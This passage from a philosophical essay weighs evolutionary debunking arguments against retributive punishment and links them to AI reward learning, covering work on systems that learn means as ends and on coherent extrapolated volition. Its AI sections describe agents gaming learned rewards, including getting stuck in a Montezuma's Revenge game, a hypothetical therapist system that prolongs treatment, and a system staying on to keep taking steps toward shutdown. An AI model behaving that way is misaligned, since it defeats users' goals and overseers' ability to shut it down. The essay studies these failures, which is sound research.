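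Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Pinocchio suffers 2 points of misery when he hands over his lunch and 5 when he resists. On any single day, giving in is better. But if he gives in, the bully comes back every day for ten days, which adds up to 20 points. If he resists, the bully comes back only once more, and the two fights add up to 10 points. If Pinocchio thinks only about today, he will give in every time. Geppetto has to make the urge to resist worth more than 3 points to him, so that he resists on the first day without working out what happens on the other nine.

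Pinocchio grows up feeling that he ought to resist bullies, even when he expects nothing good to come of it. He may come to believe that resisting bullies has value apart from its results. If he then learns that Geppetto gave him this urge, Wiegman thinks he should stop basing the belief on it, because Geppetto would have given him the urge whether or not the belief was true.

This seems right about the belief but not about the urge. Geppetto wanted Pinocchio to resist as a means to fewer beatings. Pinocchio didn't get the urge by reasoning from a wish to avoid beatings, and he doesn't keep it for that reason. If the urge amounts to a desire to resist, that desire is ultimate, and only Geppetto reasoned from means to ends. Human evolution had no designer like Geppetto, so nobody ever wanted retribution as a means to what selection favoured.

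Suppose Pinocchio moves to a school where he knows resistance never puts a bully off. He still feels the urge to resist, because Geppetto built him to feel it regardless of the results, so the urge would pass the payoff-removal test. The first premise of Wiegman's argument implies that anger would pass it too. If people valued punishment only for its expected results, the premise would be false and the argument wouldn't apply to them. So someone who accepts the argument can't also use it to show that people only ever wanted deterrence.

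### What Pinocchio may still do

Wiegman doesn't think Pinocchio should give in to bullies once he knows his history. Geppetto planned well, so following the urge to resist will probably turn out well. Pinocchio may reasonably adopt the rule "if you feel the urge to resist, resist", while believing that resisting matters only because of what it achieves.

Philosophers distinguish a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do, from a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right. A judge might sentence strictly by desert because courts that try to calculate deterrence do it badly. She would be following a retributive procedure for the sake of its results. Wiegman's argument is compatible with her doing so. It undermines only the intuitive case for saying that a sentence is right just because the offender deserves it. He directs the argument at the belief that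 punishment is good in itself in his 2017 paper, and extends it to the belief that punishment is right in itself in a later chapter.

Whether people should follow the urge depends on whether it still works. Pinocchio has no good reason to follow his urge at his new school. Petersen, Sell and colleagues argue in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice* that people's reactions to crime come partly from mechanisms that evolved to deal with exploitation inside small residential groups. They warn against assuming that these mechanisms still work properly in states with millions of people. They also argue that people evolved to reconcile with offenders as well as to punish them, depending on how valuable the offender was likely to be to them. If that is right, people may feel that a useful friend deserves forgiveness and a stranger deserves prison for the same offence. Someone who noticed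 this in herself would have a reason to distrust her feelings about who deserves what, even if she still thought that people should suffer when they deserve it.

### Pain and friendship

Wiegman has to explain why his argument doesn't also discredit the belief that pain is bad. He replies that, according to the retributive intuition, an act has value apart from its results. Deterrence is one of those results, so by definition it can't indicate that value. He thinks the intuition that pain is bad includes no such claim. Biological goods such as survival could also be part of what makes a life go well, so a feeling that evolved to protect survival might be evidence about what is good.

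The reply would be convincing if people believed only that pain is bad in some way. But many also believe that pain is bad in itself, apart from the injury it warns of. Animals evolved to dislike pain because disliking it prevented injuries. So people are using a feeling that exists because of its results to support a claim that isn't about results, as they do with retribution.

Faul (2025), in *Retributive Emotions and Retributive Intuitions*, uses friendship to illustrate the problem. A tendency to value friends helped people survive. Faul argues that, by Wiegman's reasoning, the feeling that friendship is good in itself would then be no evidence that it is. If this applies generally, intuition can't support the claim that anything is good in itself. Faul thinks this commits Wiegman to the view that everything valuable is valuable for the sake of something else.

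Wiegman could answer that his argument concerns only the value of acts, and that friendship and freedom from pain aren't acts. But a retributivist can likewise say it is good that wrongdoers get what they deserve, whoever or whatever brings it about. On this view, a rapist who suffers alone on an uninhabited island gets what he deserves without anyone doing anything to him. Wiegman would need to show that feelings about acts are less trustworthy than feelings about states of affairs when both have the same kind of history. His argument is stronger than Greene's against people who think the act of punishing has special value, but not clearly stronger against people who care about the outcome.

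### Is anger the source?

Faul also doubts that retributive judgments depend on anger. He asks readers to imagine two worlds with equal amounts of happiness and suffering. In the first, good people suffer and bad people are happy, and in the second it is the reverse. The second world seems better, and Faul thinks people can see this without feeling anything like anger.

The example has two problems. Wiegman claims that anger helps people develop retributive intuitions, which could be true even if they aren't always angry when they have them. Someone may calmly hold a conviction that she formed in anger or learned from angry parents. Good people are also better off in the second world, so a reader who doesn't care whether bad people suffer would still prefer it. A better example would compare two worlds in which good people are equally happy, but bad people are happy in the first and miserable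 in the second. Readers who calmly preferred the second would be better evidence for Faul's view.

Faul is more convincing about the experiments. Zisman and Rehren, in *The Problems of Empirically-Informed Arguments for and against Retributivism*, find serious gaps between what researchers have observed about punishment and what philosophers infer from it. In a passage that Faul quotes, they say that few studies directly examine whether anger causes retributive punishment. Others only show that anger and punishment go together, or didn't measure why people were punishing, and the few that avoid these weaknesses don't support Greene or Wiegman. In the 2002 sentencing experiment, a worse crime may have produced both more outrage and a longer sentence. Fehr and Gächter measured anger by asking players how they would feel if they met an imaginary free rider, and didn't make some players angrier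 than others.

Faul adds that if anger drives thinking about punishment in general, Wiegman's argument will also discredit deterrence and incapacitation, which Wiegman wants to keep. This objection is less of a threat because, although an angry person may overestimate how many burglaries a long sentence prevents, researchers can check the estimate against crime figures. No figures can show whether a burglar's suffering is good in itself, so people who believe it is have to rely more on their intuitions.

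Kahane thinks debunkers don't need any particular evolutionary story, as long as some story that doesn't involve moral truth is likely. That makes the causal premise easier to accept, but it also brings back the problem of pain. If Wiegman avoids that problem, he does so through a specific claim about how anger works and why, and the evidence for that claim is thin.

### A desire makes no claim

Even a successful debunking argument is about beliefs, which people need reasons for because beliefs can be false in a way that bare desires can't. A man who likes sour apples, for example, isn't claiming anything about apples that an account of his taste buds could refute.

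Kahane notes that debunking arguments in ethics assume objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anybody cares about, and that debunkers usually overlook this. People's concerns can fail to track what is good only if objectivism is true. If value comes from what people ultimately care about, there is no independent good for their concerns to track, and how they came to care is only history. Kahane also describes the unease people may feel when they learn that their sense of beauty evolved to pick out healthy and fertile partners. Learning this doesn't show that they never admired a face for its own sake.

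Few people have a bare desire for retribution, though. The woman who wants the burglar to suffer probably also thinks he deserves it, and her desire and her belief could be connected in different ways.

She may want burglars to suffer because she wants people to get what they deserve and thinks burglars deserve to suffer. If a debunking argument convinces her that she has no reason to think they deserve it, her wish should weaken. That wouldn't show that she only wanted safety, because her terminal value was that people get what they deserve, and she has only changed her mind about what burglars deserve.

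Or her belief may rest on her wish. She wants him to suffer and explains this to herself by saying that he deserves it. In that case, debunking the belief should leave the wish intact. Greene's account implies that this is the usual case, since he thinks that people feel the emotion and then invent a theory to fit it. If he is right, people who give up the theory will still want wrongdoers to suffer, and his evidence supports the view that retribution is psychologically terminal for them.

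### Sincere feelings and bad arguments

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that retributive feelings are sincere but that no argument justifies treating them as moral truths. His *Retributivism* separates three claims that people often confuse. Negative retributivism holds that nobody may punish the innocent. Permissive retributivism holds that we may punish the guilty. Positive retributivism holds that we ought to punish the guilty because they are guilty, regardless of any good it does. He thinks that most people accept the negative claim but that the positive one is hard to make sense of.

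Mackie goes through the attempts to justify the positive claim and finds them weak. One treats punishment as repayment of a debt to society. But if Jones owes Smith $10, throwing $10 away doesn't settle the debt, even though Jones loses as much as he would by paying Smith. Another holds that the offender gained an unfair advantage by breaking the rules, and that punishment removes it. On that theory, a businessman who wins a $100,000 contract by speeding to a meeting should be fined $100,000, while someone who murders a man to rob him of $1 need only be fined $1.

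These objections matter for debunking because, as Kahane points out, people may later find good reasons for a belief with a dubious origin. If Mackie is right, they have found none for the belief in positive retribution. Some retributivists would reply that desert is basic and needs no further justification, just as the badness of pain needs none. They would then be relying on intuition alone, and debunking arguments are strongest against beliefs held that way.

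But Mackie thinks resentment could evolve because it discourages further injuries without people feeling it for that reason. Natural selection would favour creatures that feel resentment, and as he puts it, "it is, so to speak, the natural selection process that does the calculating". He says this first about gratitude, which has a similar history. Rewarding a benefactor encourages further benefits, yet someone who thanks a stranger for returning her purse isn't doing so to get more help later. By the same reasoning, the evolutionary benefit of resentment doesn't make it a disguised attempt at deterrence.

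Mackie explains how onlookers came to share victims' resentment and their wish for punishment. Members of a group benefit from resenting injuries on each other's behalf, so shared hostility can spread without anybody planning it. It spreads only for some injuries, such as theft. People don't join in resenting commercial competition, although a shopkeeper may lose more to a rival than to a thief. Mackie thinks the onlookers' indignation is real, even though they might have felt none about theft under different conditions.

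A debunked wish can therefore remain terminal in the psychological sense. Philosophers sometimes call a norm brute if people hold it without deriving it from anything else, and a brute norm can have a historical explanation. Learning more about a wish's origins could still count against its terminal status in two ways.

An explanation of where the wish for retribution came from might also describe what sustains it now. Mackie says that biological and social processes both produced retributive attitudes and sustain them. But whether a man resents thieves only to win his neighbours' approval depends on his present motives, which we can't learn from how his ancestors fared.

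The explanation might also show that there was never a desire. Wiegman compares some non-prospective processes to a heat-seeking missile, which can steer by whether the heat is getting closer without any picture of its target. If anger worked only like that, it would be an impulse to lash out, with no wish for the offender to suffer. In his doctoral dissertation, *Anger and Punishment*, Wiegman traces human anger to the same ancestral trait as an aggression system in rodents, and recognises that this fits awkwardly with the idea that anger causes purposeful acts such as retribution. He argues that angry humans and other angry animals differ in degree, not in kind. People who pay to punish in secret, or accept a milder punishment so that they can explain the reason for it, seem to have some result in mind. The missile comparison therefore fits them poorly, though it may fit someone who kicks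 a door in anger.

### Does the wish survive the explanation?

People could also find out whether they still want retribution after accepting an evolutionary account of it, which would give researchers a fourth kind of test alongside removing payoffs and asking people to reflect. But none of the punishment experiments that Greene and Wiegman rely on told participants why the wish to punish might have evolved.

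Psychologists have tried a related approach. They weaken people's belief in free will, or encourage them to see human behaviour as the product of mechanisms, and then measure how severely they punish. These experiments change what people think about the offender, not about their own anger. A participant who comes to believe that a burglar couldn't have done otherwise may decide that he doesn't deserve to suffer, and stop wanting him to. She may still want people who do deserve it to suffer, for its own sake, so punishing him less wouldn't show that her wish for retribution was a proxy. If she kept punishing him, she might be ignoring desert, or might think that people can deserve punishment without free will.

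A more direct experiment would give one group a convincing account of how anger at cheats evolved, and another group an equally long account of something irrelevant, such as how thumbs evolved. Afterwards the researchers would check that people had understood and believed what they read. They would then ask whether it is good for wrongdoers to suffer when nobody benefits, and let people pay real money for fines that the offender would never discover. The answers would measure the belief and the payments would measure the wish, so the combinations would be informative:

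| After hearing how anger evolved | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| People give up the belief but pay as much as before | The wish doesn't depend on the belief, as Greene's account implies |
| People give up the belief and pay less | The wish depended on the belief, or people now disapprove of it and hold back |
| People keep the belief and pay as much as before | They don't think the explanation discredits the belief, or think they have other reasons for it |
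| People keep the belief but pay less | They may have paid partly to look good, and now think that punishing looks primitive |

None of these results would show that people had wanted deterrence all along. If they had, they wouldn't have paid for secret fines in the first place, unless they doubted the secrecy or were following a habit or a rule. To distinguish a change of mind from embarrassment, researchers could repeat the payments some weeks later, when the lesson was less fresh, and keep the experimenter from seeing who paid.

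Researchers could also tell a third group how gratitude evolved and measure how generously people reward someone who has helped them. Mackie explains gratitude and resentment in such similar ways that anyone who gives up one because of its history should have the same reason to give up the other. If people went on rewarding helpers but stopped fining cheats, the history alone wouldn't explain the difference. More likely, they already had doubts about revenge, and the evolutionary story gave them an acceptable reason to drop it.

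## What goes wrong when an AI system learns a means as if it were an end?

Engineers often train AI systems to infer what people want from their choices, but people can make the same choice for different reasons. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. If the assistant mistakes the second case for the first, it will keep serving her food she dislikes.

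A system that watches people fine thieves has to work out whether those people want thieves to lose money for its own sake or only want less theft.

### From choices to rewards

A reward function assigns every state its reward, which, unlike its value, leaves out whatever is expected to follow. Because it is hard to write a good one by hand, engineers often estimate it from choices. In the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that she adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to pick the larger total:

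probability of choosing clip A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, 1 into about 0.73 and −1 into about 0.27. A computer then searches for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most probable.

This model ignores what the person expects to happen after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, even though she cares only about winning. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a more realistic score:

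score of a clip = rewards of all states before the last + value of the last state

Suppose people choose by this score, but the system assumes that they count only rewards. Marklund and colleagues work out what it learns from pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state. The starting state adds the same reward to both scores, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states, which the system mistakes for a difference in reward. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward it learns for each state equals that state's value plus a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The system has therefore learned every means as an end, weighted by how much good people expected from it. From longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

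### How a small mistake becomes a large one

Marklund and colleagues call this mixing conflation. A proxy reward, the one the system actually maximises, conflates reward and value if it is a weighted average of them:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The weight β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. The definition also allows multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant, since neither changes which behaviour scores highest.

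One might expect a small β to do little harm. Engineers often reward intermediate steps deliberately, because a system learns faster when it doesn't have to wait until the end for any reward. But Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states in which a small β is disastrous:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental state, which works with a small chance ε |
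| Instrumental state | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal state |
| Terminal state | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. In those 102 steps it earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is stay in the instrumental state and lose 1 at every step.

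Now suppose that the proxy is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it pays 1 instead of −1:

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cycling through all three states | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour. The terminal state still has twenty times the proxy reward, but the agent can reach it only once in about a hundred steps.

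A proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a weight on value, β, of about 0.1. Being in the instrumental state saves the agent an average wait of 100 steps, each worth about 0.186, so its value is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state. The weighted average is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 ≈ 1. Even a β of about 0.06 would be enough to trap the agent, because it would raise the proxy reward above the 0.2 or so that the agent gets from cycling.

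The long wait is essential to the trap. When Marklund and colleagues plot the example, they also use M = 20, but with ε = 1/15. A cycle then takes only 17 steps and earns an average of 21/17 ≈ 1.24 per step under the proxy, so an agent that would get 1 for staying would keep cycling. It would be trapped only if the proxy reward in the instrumental state were more than 1.25.

The first theorem generalises the example. However small the degree of conflation, the agent will stay in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Another theorem covers a system that learns from one-step comparisons and so mistakes value entirely for reward. Such a system goes wrong for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds a modest threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε = 1/100.

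A less capable agent would do less harm. One that chose at random between staying and moving would take about 203 steps to complete a cycle and earn 20 − 2 = 18, or 0.09 per step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any fixed objective defined by outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Separating means from ends would therefore remove only one source of error.

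### A village that never stops punishing

The three states that Marklund and colleagues describe can also illustrate punishment, though they don't discuss it. Suppose the common state is ordinary life in a village where somebody steals on one day in a hundred. The villagers can respond with a day of punishment, which has a reward of −1 because it takes effort and causes ill feeling. They punish thieves only because this restores cooperation, which has a reward of 20. Ordinary life then resumes.

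An AI system that learns from the villagers' choices sees them punish the theft rather than ignore it, and gives a day of punishment a small positive reward. If the villagers put the system in charge, it will never end a punishment, because ending it would bring one good day followed by about a hundred days with nobody to punish. The villagers would lose 1 every day while the system maximised the reward it learned from them.

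According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when it has two kinds of state. The first offers high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. The second offers high value and can be visited often, but its own reward is well below average. Punishment plausibly involves both kinds of state, since people can be reconciled only after a quarrel, while a punishment can last as long as the punisher likes.

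The clearest real example comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward function rewarded it for being close to the key.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned from transcripts of good therapy might reward each short abstention. Since a cured patient leaves, the system could get more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely. The company would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then settle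 on another intermediate step.

In one case, the designer wants the system to shut down. If the system learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

These examples are weaker evidence than the theorems, but the theorems apply only to the three-state case. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards probably won't be exact weighted averages of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The failure also requires an agent that can stay in an intermediate state without anyone stopping it.

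### Throwing away a real end

A designer who wanted to avoid endless punishment might make the opposite mistake of having the system assume that people punish only for the results. Suppose the system finds a way to restore cooperation the day after a theft without punishing anyone, perhaps by quietly repaying the victim. A cycle now takes 101 days and earns 20, or about 0.20 a day. If the villagers wanted only cooperation, this would be a small improvement on the earlier 0.19.

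But suppose the villagers also want thieves to get what they deserve, and a day of deserved punishment has a net value of 5 to them. The old cycle was then worth 25/102 ≈ 0.25 a day, and they lose about a fifth of that under the shortcut. The shortcut would still be an improvement by the system's own measure. Villagers would notice a punishment that never ended, but they might find it harder to say what was missing if the village was peaceful but thieves went free.

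The designer can't correct this by giving the system a reward of 5 for every day of punishment, because the best policy would then be to punish someone every day forever. People who want retribution usually want a particular theft punished once and in proportion, so the reward has to depend on what the thief did and how much he has already suffered.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions that goals must meet before a reward function based on the latest event can express them. Four are standard axioms of rational choice. The fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, implies that an earlier event can't reverse which of two later events is better. Wanting people to get what they deserve violates this condition. Consider two gambles, and suppose that nothing further follows from either:

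- There is a half chance that a man steals and a court then fines him, and a half chance that nothing happens.
- There is a half chance that he steals and gets away with it, and a half chance that a court fines him though he stole nothing.

A theft is equally likely in both gambles, and so is a fine. If later events count as much as earlier ones, the condition requires a person to be indifferent between the gambles. A retributivist will prefer the first, because in the second either a guilty man goes free or an innocent man is fined. A reward that depends only on whether a court fines a man therefore can't express her preference. It could if the system's record of the fine included whether the man was guilty. Without that information, the system can't learn desert as an end, however many choices it observes.

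### Learning beliefs and goals together

To avoid both mistakes, Marklund and Van Roy propose using people's choices to estimate the reward of each state and the value people think it has. The value estimate reflects people's beliefs about what leads to what, including false ones. The system then discards that estimate and pursues the rewards.

Comparing clips can separate terminal from instrumental values because a state adds its reward to the score if the clip passes through it, but adds its value if the clip ends there. In the village, people would nearly always prefer a clip that ends with a thief's punishment to one that ends with the theft ignored, because they expect cooperation to follow. If both clips instead end with cooperation restored, one after a day of punishment and the other after an ordinary day, the endings have the same value and the clips differ only in the reward of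 the day before. If punishment lowers that day's reward by 1, villagers will choose the clip with punishment about 27 per cent of the time. If they want punishment for itself and it raises the day's reward by 1 overall, they will choose that clip about 73 per cent of the time. These comparisons serve the same purpose as a payoff-removal test.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers people's goals under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses what people want over the long run. The second is that people compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using the same, possibly wrong, picture of the world for both.

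The method was tested on simulated choices. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them wrongly believed that it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid. This person placed a high value on the other corners because they seemed close to the goal. The two made different choices, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future weighed more heavily in the choices, and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state.

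An error of 0.1 may still be too large. In the three-state example, where rewards range from −1 to 20, raising the instrumental state's reward by about 1.2 is enough to trap the agent. That is an error of less than 0.06 on the scale used for the 0.1 figure. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly.

Real people may not choose by Marklund and Van Roy's score either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible, and finds that this predicts real people's choices better than summed reward does. Marklund and Van Roy object that a system can recover goals from regret only if people's beliefs are correct. Their own method also fails if people judge by regret and have false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior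 for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead assumes that researchers already know how a person forms beliefs about what an AI system did. Even then, the person's feedback leaves some ambiguity about their values.

### What behaviour can't settle

Some researchers try to infer people's goals directly from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

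Take a victim who always fines thieves, even in secret. All of these descriptions fit her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Thieves to lose money | Competently |
| Nothing | She fines thieves regardless of what she wants |
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | She takes the most rewarding action available, without looking ahead |
| Thieves to keep their money | She always does the opposite of what would satisfy her |

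The second description is an extreme version of habit, and the last is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule these out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. The second and third descriptions are nearly as short as any could be, because they do little more than restate her actions. The last is about as short as the first, since it reverses both the reward and the planner. A realistic description would probably be longer than the second and third, because it would have to specify each of her biases and how strong it is. This claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

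More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The experiments on secret punishment also add only facts about behaviour, so researchers can learn about motives from them only by assuming, for example, that people understood the instructions and weren't trying to frustrate their own wishes. Marklund and Van Roy similarly assume that people choose the clip they prefer more often than not. If the system assumed the reverse, it would infer opposite goals from the same data.

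Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. No sensible engineer would conclude that the victim wants thieves to prosper. But it is much less obvious whether she wants thieves to lose money or fines them out of habit, and a system's conclusion could depend on how common its designers think such habits are. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgments about rationality differ between cultures, and that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

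### Separating ends from means in preference data

Most research on learning human values doesn't try to separate means from ends. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that 90 per cent of the papers it analyses treat values as measurable, largely without defining them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback. Annotators considered whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training combined their judgments into one reward signal, which can't distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing preference.

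*Constructive Alignment* (2026) separates several layers of preference, including instrumental goals, where people judge actions by how well they achieve something else, and abstract values such as security and benevolence, which are relatively persistent across cultures. Persistence doesn't make something an end, though, since people in most cultures also want money.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer people's values from their choices or only pick up superficial patterns. Each model saw examples of a user choosing between AI tools. In one set, the user always preferred a tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. Nine models predicted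 the choice that matched the user's value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised this to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The low score also doesn't clearly show a mistake, because the examples fit both patterns equally well. Preferring the value to the style is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although most people would share it. The benchmark doesn't separate ends from means, because Ashkinaze and colleagues follow Frankfurt in defining deep values as what people want to want, and people can want to want something only because it is useful.

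*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to a test of means and ends, but it examines the preferences of language models themselves. It uses 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that can lead to either of two end states with stated probabilities. In one, the first starting state has a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the second has a 20 per cent chance. If a model wants the starting states only as means, its ratings of them should follow from its ratings of the endings. The ratings fit this pattern more closely in larger models, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

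Researchers could put the same questions to people about punishment. Suppose a woman rates a street without burglaries at 10 and a street with them at 0. She believes the street has a 70 per cent chance of being free of burglaries if a court punishes a burglar, and a 20 per cent chance if the court lets him go. As a means to a safe street, punishing him is worth 7 to her and letting him go is worth 2. If she rates punishing him 8 points above letting him go, her belief about safety explains 5 of those points, and researchers could look for what else she wants from punishment to explain the other 3.

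## What should a system that extrapolates human values do with retribution?

Suppose researchers found out how much of the woman's support for punishing burglars depends on her belief about safety, and how much is a wish to see them punished for its own sake. An AI system built to act on people's values would still need a rule for that wish. It could satisfy the wish, work out what she would want after reflection, or ignore the wish because evolution explains it. These rules correspond, respectively, to removing the payoff, asking what people endorse, and debunking. All three began as ways to learn about people, and they have different consequences when a powerful AI system follows them as instructions.

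### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the best-known plan for such a system, intended for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The plan starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't really help him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would want under better conditions.

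The system works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people change by dealing with one another, and someone who reflected alone in a padded cell might end up with very different wishes. Before counting a person's desire, the system also checks whether the person wants that desire counted.

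The system then looks for what Yudkowsky calls coherence, which means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people strongly object. The wishes also need little *spread*, meaning that the system can predict them, and little *muddle*, meaning that they don't contradict themselves. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. A wish also counts for less the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now, which Yudkowsky calls its *distance*. Yudkowsky was unsure about these rules, and later in the same essay he suggested leaving most of them for humanity to choose.

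The system should mostly not intervene where people's wishes diverge. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the plan on Arbital, gives an example in which people agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. The system should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the toppings. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the system to shut down safely rather than guess. He also thought of the plan as a first step, which the extrapolated people could replace with anything they liked better.

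### What happens to a wish that others suffer

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The system looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his motive is hatred and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The system predicts that Fred would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

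The system reaches this result because Fred has gentle ideals. If he believed that men should avenge insults and wished he were less soft-hearted, he would grow more vengeful as he came closer to the person he wished to be. Fred's stated reason was also false, whereas someone who calmly thinks that Steve deserves to suffer for what he did may have no hidden motive for the system to find.

Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family from *Romeo and Juliet*, but might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. That argument about consequences could persuade someone who hadn't thought about feuds. But someone who wants the Capulets' suffering for its own sake could accept all of it and still want a revenge that started no feud, which a superintelligence could probably arrange.

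Yudkowsky also gives a general reason to expect hatred to drop out of the extrapolation. He argues that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their wishes cancel, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. The argument is plausible for hatred between groups but doesn't apply well to retribution. People on both sides of a feud want murderers punished, and even a thief may want other thieves punished. Most participants in Bauer and Poama's survey leaned towards the view that criminals deserve to suffer even if this benefits no one. If that view survived extrapolation, people's retributive wishes would add up too.

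Yudkowsky worried that under extrapolation, only 20 per cent of people might turn out to care about kindness, and that the rest might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the system, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could stop the system but not change the result.

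### Two burglary victims

To compare the rules, imagine that the same man has burgled both Ruth and Owen. Ruth wants him to suffer in proportion to what he did, for its own sake. Owen wants his neighbours to be safe, and he supports prison only because he thinks it prevents burglaries. At present they would vote for the same sentence. Now suppose an AI system makes every home impossible to burgle. Punishment would no longer prevent burglaries, and the system must decide whether to punish the man anyway.

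If the system acts on every motive that persists without its payoff, Ruth's wish counts. Owen's support for prison doesn't persist, so the system acts only on his wish for safety. The best argument for this rule is that the system doesn't have to guess who people might become, and designers can't pass off their own ideals as what people would want on reflection. People can also check the result against what they want today.

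But the rule admits much worse wishes than Ruth's. A man who wants his former wife to be miserable may want it for its own sake, and so may someone who wants people of another religion to burn. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also count, so the system would supply the drug he is trying to give up. The rule would admit some habits too, since they can persist without a reward. At worst, the system would use enormous power to act on grudges that people would soon have regretted.

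### When the procedure decides

A system could instead act only on what people endorse after reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition is an elaborate version of this rule. Arbital argues for it with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence around their own values and tell it to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to tell it to find out what they would want if they understood more, and people today may be just as wrong about something. A system that acted on Ruth's present wish would deny her the chance to change her mind first.

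This rule's effect on Ruth's wish depends on how the system makes her reflect. If it has her repeatedly picture the burglar's cell, as Brandt's procedure might, her wish may fade. If it asks what sort of person she wishes she were, and she admires judges who never let pity sway them, her wish may grow stronger. Reflection could also make Owen less merciful, if he learned more about victims and concluded that he had been ignoring what burglars deserve.

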